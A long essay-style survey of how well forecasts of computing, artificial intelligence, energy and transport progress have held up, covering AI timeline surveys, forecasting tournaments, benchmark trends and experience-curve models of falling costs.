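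Moore also argued that heat would not be a serious obstacle to the trend, and that engineers could reduce the number of defective chips if the effort was worth the money. His projection depended only on ten more years of improvement in a process that factories already used, whereas Stine's speed curve depended on somebody inventing a new kind of vehicle.

Gordon Bell, head of research and development at the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment, made a similar forecast about prices in 1975. A shared computer with eight megabytes of memory cost $1 million, and he expected it to cost $8,000 in 1997, a fall of about 20 per cent a year. His forecast for that machine was almost exactly right, but he did not foresee that mass production would cut prices further, so that people would buy 100 million personal computers a year.

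Three years earlier, Bell had been much more cautious. In *The Folly of Prediction*, he recalled telling an audience at MIT in 1972 that chips would improve for six more years and then level off. He said he made the mistake because he was an engineer working on products that took about three years to develop, and he couldn't see past the next two generations.

Bell also described a panel of experts that the US Navy's supply command questioned in 1969 about the next fifteen years of computing. Most of their predictions were far off. They expected large memories to reach about four megabytes. Computers at the time stored data in tiny magnetic rings, which chips replaced within a decade. The panel also predicted that punched-card readers would reach a peak of 1,500 cards a minute in 1974, apparently unaware that faster ones were already on sale.

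Bell and Gray found that Bell's forecasts had usually been too cautious about hardware and too hopeful about software. In 1960 he expected computers to recognise speech by 1980, but he later decided that the problem had needed forty years. The head of RCA's laboratories was even more hopeful in 1962, when he described one machine that would type what people said, another that would translate it and a third that would speak the translation. That forecast greatly overestimated what computers would understand, although six years later RCA was much too pessimistic about how many computers there would be.

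### One big computer or millions of small ones

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, came to his ideas about computing by timing himself at work. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), he reported that about 85 per cent of his thinking time went on preparation, such as finding information, plotting graphs and doing calculations. A computer could take over much of this if the user could ask a question and get an answer at once, instead of handing in a stack of cards and waiting. But a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so Licklider proposed that many people share each machine. He imagined a network of "thinking centers" within ten or fifteen years, which would also do the work of libraries.

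Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, had worked out how to send data across a network in small blocks. In "The Future Computer Utility" (1967), he imagined a family with a home console connected to a distant computer. The family would use it to send messages, check whether a local shop had a shirt in the right size, pay bills, work out their taxes, look things up in an automated library and get reminders of anniversaries. People now do all of this online, though usually on their own machines.

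Sharing a computer made economic sense in the 1960s. Under Grosch's law, a rule of thumb, a computer's power rose with the square of its price, so a machine that cost ten times as much did a hundred times the work. A hundred customers sharing it would pay a tenth as much in total as they would for a hundred small machines. Kenneth Knight measured the performance of hundreds of computers and found that the rule held for machines of the period. Kahn and Wiener's prediction of computing "on a metered basis" followed the same logic as electricity supply, in which one power station could serve a town more cheaply than a generator in every house.

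The microprocessor, a processor on a single chip, reversed this advantage. Intel began selling one in 1971, and by 1975 hobbyists could buy the Altair, a small computer in kit form, for about $400. A chip maker could spread the cost of a design over millions of copies, so the cheapest computing now came from small machines that sold in large numbers. Even Moore had left open whether homes would have their own computers when he wrote in 1965 that chips would lead to "home computers—or at least terminals connected to a central computer".

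Some people did expect individuals to own computers. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's designers, said in 1962 that there was no reason why the average boy or girl could not master a personal computer. *Year 2000* (1967), a report on American forecasts in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, had home computers in its headline. According to a recollection on the website Fourmilab, almost everybody in the trade would have expected computers in every home. Later events easily colour such memories, and at least one prominent figure had doubts. In 1977 Ken Olsen, the president of Digital Equipment, predicted that there would be no market for home computers, although Bell had by then spent about ten years studying how colleagues used computers at home. Olsen's defenders say he meant a computer that would run the house.

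Owning a computer also changed what people did with it, which few forecasters considered. Paying by the minute encourages short, practical tasks like the ones on Baran's list, while an owner can spend all evening playing games, rewriting a letter or trying a budget with different figures. The first spreadsheet for personal computers, VisiCalc, went on sale in 1979, and many small businesses bought a computer just to use it. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* makes the general point that people often use a technology for something quite different from what its inventors had in mind.

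Forecasters were partly right about the shared computer. Bell and Gray observed in 1997 that people no longer shared computers to save money, but still shared them to reach information that many people wanted. The web works this way, and cloud companies now rent out computing and charge by usage, much as Kahn and Wiener predicted. Experts in the 1960s foresaw many computing services, which helps explain why computing scored so well with Albright's panel. Their large errors were about the price, number and ownership of computers. RCA's highest forecast for 2000 amounted to roughly one computer for every 1,300 people in the United States, but in 2013 the Census Bureau reported that 83.8 per cent of households had a computer.

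## Forecasts of machine intelligence from 1950 to 2026

Many founders of artificial intelligence expected machines to match human thought within a few decades. Their dates proved much too early, even though RCA's forecasts of the number of computers in the same years were far too low. Since about 2021, most errors in forecasting what AI can do have been underestimates.

### What the founders predicted

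Turing (1950) made the first precise forecast. He imagined a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of its judges, though many researchers thought the pose made the test too easy. The forecast had clearly come true by 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, found that interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing expected the computer to need about a billion binary digits of storage. An ordinary home computer had that much by 2000, but nobody had yet written a program that could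 play the game so well.

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell gave their four predictions only ten years to come true. The article reproduces a dinner speech that Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence for the predictions, including a program that found proofs in logic, one that played draughts fairly well and a computer in Illinois that composed music. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few such programs.

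| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators are right at most 70% of the time | About 2000 | 2025 at the latest |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 on a loose reading, the 2020s on a strict one |
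| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | Date disputed, but well after 1967 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most theories in psychology are programs or "qualitative statements" | 1967 | Programs never became the usual form |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Not yet |
| I. J. Good, 1962: machines that design better machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Not by then |
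| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so about the 1990s | Not by then |

The theorem prediction is hard to date because it required a computer to both discover and prove a theorem. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but a person had thought of the conjecture. In emails with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment is generous, since the chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had allowed, but every prediction except the one about psychology eventually came true in some form.

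Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" is often dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to 1960 in a separate study of old AI forecasts, and found that the context makes it less extreme. Simon added that people would keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services, so he expected employers to go on hiring people for much of the work that machines could do. Even so, no machine in 2026 can do all the work of a plumber or a nurse.

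In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. This is his best-known forecast, but he probably did not make it. He denied saying it, and the article contains several errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". His genuine forecasts were still optimistic. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before they had done so.

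In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years.

Other experts were much more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed in 1963 that people tend to extend the past in a straight line when technology grows exponentially, so most prophecies are "far too conservative". But he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. In 1972 a poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said between 20 and 50, and 42 per cent said more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about how the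 poll was run, but the results suggest that the founders' famous forecasts were bolder than typical opinion in their field, at least after its first disappointments.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the middle of any range. The dates often differed by fifty years or more. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones. A date that far ahead is soon enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. The data did not support a rival theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12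 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The paper's often-cited finding that experts did no better than amateurs rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala read as "expert" recorded how a prediction had been justified. Several people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong compared the real groups, dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54 per cent of predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, 47 per cent of those by futurists, 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers and 13 per cent of those by everyone else. The groups therefore differed in the dates they predicted, but the numbers of predictions are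 small and the comparison does not measure accuracy.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions had much the same spread as the whole collection, and inferred that newer predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this comparison is biased. Suppose that in 1990 half of all forecasters said 20 years and half said 40. By 2012 only the 20-year forecasts could have failed, so the failures would all be short forecasts whatever the quality of the reasoning. In a cleaned version with 65 predictions, forecasts from before and after 2000 had similar time horizons, but the six from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is less than 2 per cent, so the founders do seem to have been unusually optimistic.

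Any collection of public statements also over-represents enthusiasts, because someone who expects AI in 2090 has little reason to announce it. Surveys therefore give a fairer picture of expert opinion. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

### What AI researchers have told surveys

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled several groups in 2012 and 2013, and the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. The sample leaned towards believers in machine intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the field's most cited researchers.

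Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, and her colleagues have since run a series of surveys that invite everyone who published at leading AI conferences, or a random half of them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which had 352 replies. The team asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fits a curve to each respondent's answers and averages the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

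| Survey | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in just over a year. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys. A smaller 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060, so expert opinion seems to have been stable until language models changed it. The median date for the first general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus moved even further, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). As of April 2026, the 2023 round was still the most recent large survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

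The last column of the table gives reason for caution about such answers. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates forecast for these two milestones are about 70 years apart. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, could not explain the gap, which has appeared in all three surveys. The wording of the question also affected the answers in another way. Respondents who chose a year for each probability gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task within 17 years, while those who chose a probability for each year put the same chance at 34 years.

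In two surveys from the late 2010s, people outside the field expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than AI researchers did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* found that the typical American respondent gave it a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, decades earlier than the experts expected it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a survey from January and February 2017 in which the non-experts' median date was 2039.

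A survey can show what a profession believes and how quickly it changes its mind, but not yet whether the main dates are right, since none of them has arrived. The shorter-range questions are more useful for judging accuracy. In 2016 the respondents expected machines to translate languages well by 2024 and to write good school essays by 2026. Both happened early, and ChatGPT was writing passable essays at the end of 2022. But the researchers were not always too cautious. According to the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 15 of 18 tasks on the 2016 list had later expected dates in the newer surveys, so researchers had become less hopeful about many tasks shortly before progress sped up.

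### The Riemann hypothesis, and what the survey asked

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to be the last of the 39 tasks to become feasible for AI. They gave it even odds of being feasible within 27 years, or by 2050. They expected proving theorems good enough for a top journal to take 22 years.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the Millennium problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with its model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The release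 came about three years after the survey and 24 years before the median date.

The survey's task was to solve such a problem "without more input from humans", but Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so a strict judge could say that this proof does not count. However, the survey also defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year of trying. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had mostly given its model a single prompt for each problem. On any reasonable reading, AI has reached this milestone or come very close to it, decades before the researchers thought it more likely than not.

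A median forecast of 2050 leaves half the probability for earlier years, so one early arrival cannot refute it. Respondents to the same survey also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027. If they were consistent, they gave mathematics alone at least that chance. An event with a one-in-ten chance is surprising, but its occurrence does not show that the forecast was badly wrong. The predicted order of events is stronger evidence against the forecast. Respondents expected a machine to wire a new house ten years before one solved a Millennium problem, and robots are still not close to working as electricians.

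In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why AI dates are so uncertain. They argued that insight, unlike steady work, cannot be extrapolated, and asked how anyone would estimate the time needed to prove the hypothesis. They guessed from its age that a proof was probably not close, and it came 14 years later.

### Forecasters who gave probabilities

Tournaments give a cleaner test than surveys because their questions have near deadlines and agreed rules for settling them. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of hard school competition problems, the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent by June 2022. It scored 50.3 per cent, roughly what they had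 expected for 2025. Their forecasts were also too low on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge (57.1 per cent against a result of 67.5), and slightly too low on recognising actions in video. They were too high only on resistance to deliberately misleading images (70.4 per cent against a result of 66.6).

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 people. About half were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. The others were mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or climate. The institute later worked out how much probability each group had given to what happened. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three benchmarks. The table adds the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils,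 where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Knowing the field helped. On average, the experts gave the true outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the people chosen for their good judgement did, but both groups were surprised. The four results amount to one large miss, because the same improvement in language models drove all of them. The same participants were too hopeful about cheap hydrogen from renewable power and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they repeated, on a small scale, the mid-century pattern of overrating energy and underrating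 computers.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Most of their questions will take years to settle. One scenario described "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer. The institute asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that this scenario came closest to the truth, and the average answer was 23 per cent. It first reported this figure as the chance the average expert gave to rapid progress, but changed the wording after a reader challenged it in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

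A third group did much better. At the start of 2025, an online survey collected predictions for that year, mostly from people who already expected AI to advance fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of them expected machines to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks about AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the survey's organisers, reports that the group underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. These forecasters were predicting only a year ahead and had already seen the sharp rise of 2023 and 2024, so their success is weak evidence that they are right about 2030.

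Benchmark designers have underestimated AI progress, as the early tournament forecasters did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now take only months to master tests meant to stay difficult for years. The best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions designed to be about as hard as an exam can get.

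### Extending the curve

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model for Open Philanthropy is the best-known attempt to derive a date for machine intelligence from computing power. She started from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years, or about a billion seconds, which gave her a low estimate of the computation it might take to train a machine of similar ability. Her high estimate was the computation done by all of evolution, about 10^41 operations. She spread her probability over several estimates in this range. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how fast programs' computing needs would fall and how much companies would spend, and used these projections to estimate when someone could afford each amount of computation.

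Cotra's model gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that transforms the economy, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. It is too early to check either date, but one input has already turned out too cautious. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. The model's main weakness is that its starting estimates span 17 powers of ten, so the weights Cotra put on them largely determined the date.

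The evaluation group METR avoids this problem by measuring what models can do. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon was about an hour and had been doubling every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours.

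Extrapolating the seven-month doubling trend in March 2025 would have given a horizon of about seven hours for November 2026, a quarter of the actual 27 hours. METR noted at the time that progress since 2024 looked faster, doubling about every four months. That rate gives 32 hours, which is close to the actual figure, but the comparison is rough because METR has since had to add harder tasks to the test. A 27-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for three working days. The model fails half of the tasks of that length, and the tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be checked.

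The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a stricter version of this measure, the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. These may turn out fairly accurate, because in METR's past results the 80 per cent horizon was often between a tenth and a fifth of the 50 per cent one, which would now put it at roughly three to five hours. If so, forecasters who can see a measured trend are no longer surprised by it.

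Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can still measure progress after models reach the top of any single test. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, equal to about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI described the increase that month as faster than the earlier trend. The index measures how fast the best models are improving relative to earlier ones, but a given score does not translate clearly into the work a model can do, so using the index to date human-level AI requires a further assumption.

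Some forecasters have also overestimated how fast AI would improve. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and overtake people. It predicted that by the middle of 2025 coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most of the others were on schedule. Its boldest predictions are for 2027, starting in March with an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The 2025 results are weak evidence about those predictions, because the scenario depends on progress speeding up once AI does much of the research.

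### Cars, scans and housework

In the same years, well-known technology executives were much too optimistic about how soon intelligent machines would be in ordinary use. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would carry most of its passengers within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Driverless taxis now operate in a number of cities, but people still drive nearly all the world's cars.

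In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the basic work behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year and that radiologists' pay had risen by nearly half in a decade. Hinton was partly right about the technology, which matches specialists at finding many particular abnormalities. But reading scans is only part of the job, hospitals need someone to take legal responsibility, and faster reading has led doctors to order more scans.

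Household robots were on the RAND panel's list in 1964 and are still mostly absent. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years. Even the capability came late. Robots can now fold laundry in demonstrations, but usually slowly, and the first general-purpose models for the home have relied on remote human operators for difficult chores.

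Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, tried to correct this kind of optimism. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has graded himself every New Year's Day since. Many predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he expected no affordable robot that could navigate almost any American home before 2035, and so far nobody has come close to building one. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from already published work, a description that fits large language models very well.

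Brooks's clearest miss was his 2018 prediction that no driverless taxi service in a large American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks replies that remote staff still help the cars when the software cannot handle a situation, and that people in 2018 understood "self-driving" to mean no human help at all. That is a fair point about the technology, but the cars carry passengers without a driver, and most judges would say he was eight years too cautious.

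Brooks deserves credit for publicly scoring his own predictions, which few forecasters do. But "no earlier than" predictions favour sceptics because they can fail only if something happens too soon, so anyone who names distant enough dates will have a nearly perfect record for years. Enthusiasts set short deadlines, so their errors become clear quickly.

### Which way the recent errors lean

There is good evidence that forecasters now underestimate what AI can do, but less that they overestimate how soon people will use it. The questions put to Steinhardt's forecasters, and those in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey, were all chosen before anyone knew the answers, and the largest errors were underestimates. The exceptions are *AI 2027*, whose forecasts were too high, and the well-informed group of 2025, whose forecasts were about right.

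The second half rests on weaker evidence because it relies on famous remarks by people such as Musk and Hinton. These remarks are remembered because they were wrong, and several of the speakers had something to sell. The 2025 survey asked the same people to forecast both benchmarks and revenue, and their revenue forecasts were too low. Even enthusiasts underestimated how quickly customers would pay for AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release, with no new factories, roads or licences.

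A division between software and physical work fits these cases better. Forecasters have been too cautious about mathematics, programming and software sales, and too hopeful about cars and household robots, both in what the machines could do and in how many people would use them. Radiology falls in between because its software has to fit into the work of a hospital. AI researchers have partly adjusted their forecasts to this pattern. Those surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for automating truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, and an earlier date for automating their own job. Yet when the 2023 survey asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics.

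## Measured rates of improvement across technologies

Long records of cost and performance allow technologies to be compared without relying on forecasts or later assessments of those forecasts. Computing has improved several times as fast as most energy and transport technologies for more than a century. But "energy" is a poor category because it includes both solar panels, which have become thousands of times cheaper since the 1950s, and American nuclear power, which has become more expensive.

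### Two formulas for falling costs

In the simplest model, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the cost of one unit after t years, p₀ is the starting cost, e is about 2.718, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by 9.5 per cent a year and halves about every seven years. Researchers call this a generalised Moore's law, although Moore wrote about the number of components on a chip.

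The experience curve relates cost to production instead of time. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 for aeroplanes, so it is also known as Wright's law. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which applies it to fusion power stations, gives the usual form:

Y = aX^b

In the equation Y = aX^b, Y is the average cost of a unit, X is the total number produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number. Every doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^b, called the "learning rate". If b is −0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent. Going from one unit to two then cuts the cost by the same percentage as going from one million to two million.

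If costs fall with time alone, a buyer can wait, but if they fall with production, somebody has to buy the expensive early units. The data rarely show which model is right because, as Devendra Sahal pointed out, the two give the same result when total production grows at a steady rate. If that rate is g and the starting total is X₀, then X = X₀e^(gt), and the experience curve becomes Y = aX₀^b × e^(bgt). This is a constant percentage fall each year, with μ equal to b times g. For example, if total production grows by 30 per cent a year and the learning rate is 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 8 per cent a year, and both formulas fit perfectly. The models can be told apart only when the growth rate of production changes.

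Solar power may soon provide such a change. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) extended the yearly trend and estimated that solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. They point out that installations cannot keep growing at the present rate, because solar and wind would then supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. When they used the experience curve and allowed for slower growth, they got $12 to $15. The choice of formula changes the estimate by less than a factor of two, even over 25 years.

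### How well the trends predict

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology's production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. Because a curve that fits the past may still be useless for prediction, they used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

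The experience curve did best, with the constant yearly percentage close behind. A more complicated formula combining the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it. They also found that total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's argument requires. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond et al., 2017) later found that the two main formulas usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster gains little by checking one against the other.

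Computing stands out for how fast it improves. In data from Nagy and colleagues, the cost of beer has followed the same kind of exponential curve as the cost of computer memory, only much more slowly. The data suggest that Bill Gates was wrong to call exponential improvement rare when he said, in remarks they quote, that people had been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. In their model, the cost changes each year by the average trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate, so a bad year is not automatically followed by a catch-up. They tested it on 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. The basic formula for the error is:

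average of (ℰ ÷ K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

- ℰ is the forecast error, the natural logarithm of the actual cost minus that of the forecast cost.
- K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, a measure of how bumpy the record is.
- m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend.
- τ is the number of years ahead.

The τ in the last bracket comes from accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. Misjudging the trend matters more in longer forecasts and less when there is more data. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for K also being an estimate.

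Their forecast of solar panel prices starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity and uses 33 yearly changes, with a trend of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, so the last bracket is 17 + 289/33, or about 25.8. Multiplying by 32/30 gives 27.5, whose square root is 5.2. Multiplying that by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.79 in the logarithm of the price, or a factor of 2.2. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents per watt, with a typical range of 7 to 33 cents.

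That range is too narrow, because real shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond correct for this, which raises the typical error in the solar forecast to a factor of about 2.8 and leaves a 5 per cent chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. The forecast has held up well so far. Its central figure for 2023 was about 33 cents in 2020 dollars, and Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual price that year at 26 cents.

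Across all the technologies, forecasts more than about eleven years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

### Computing, energy and transport compared

*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) compared information and energy technologies over more than a century. It tracked functions instead of particular devices. For energy storage, for example, it recorded the most energy per kilogram that any type of battery could hold at each date. Information technologies improved by 19 to 37 per cent a year and energy technologies by 3 to 13 per cent. There was a gap in every period for which the paper had data, starting in the nineteenth century, so forecasters in 1967 could have measured it if they had collected the figures.

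*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports measured rates for thirty narrower technologies. *A Quantitative Analysis of Possible Futures of Autonomous Transport* (Benson, Sumanth and Colling, 2018) calculates the annual increase in how far an inflation-adjusted dollar could move a tonne of freight. The table lists selected rates from all three works, with the doubling time each rate implies.

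| What improved | Period | Rate per year | Years to double (about) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a processor chip | 1972–2006 | 36% | 2 | Triulzi and Magee |
| Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 31% | 2–3 | Koh and Magee |
| Solar capacity per dollar | 1968–2009 | 9.5% | 7 | Triulzi and Magee |
| Engine power per dollar | 1896–2002 | 6.4% | 11 | Koh and Magee |
| Stored battery energy per dollar | 1950–2005 | 3.1% | 22 | Koh and Magee |
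| Air freight per dollar | 1954–2004 | 5.5% | 13 | Benson and colleagues |
| Rail freight per dollar | 1890–2001 | 1.9% | 37 | Benson and colleagues |
| Road freight per dollar | 1947–2001 | 0.6% | 116 | Benson and colleagues |

The freight figures reflect fuel prices, wages and regulation as well as technology, but all of these affect what a customer pays. At the measured rate for road freight, costs would take from 1947 until the 2060s to halve.

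One transport technology, passenger aircraft, seems to contradict the pattern. Triulzi and Magee measure its performance as the number of passengers multiplied by speed, and give it an improvement rate of 12.2 per cent a year, faster than that of solar panels. But their aircraft data cover only 1926 to 1975, when airliners grew from small propeller aircraft to the Boeing 747. Had the trend continued, the best airliner of 2000 would have been about 21 times as capable as the best of 1975. At the 747's speed, it would have needed room for roughly 8,000 people. A measured trend is better evidence than an opinion, but a forecast that extended this one beyond 1975 would have been badly wrong.

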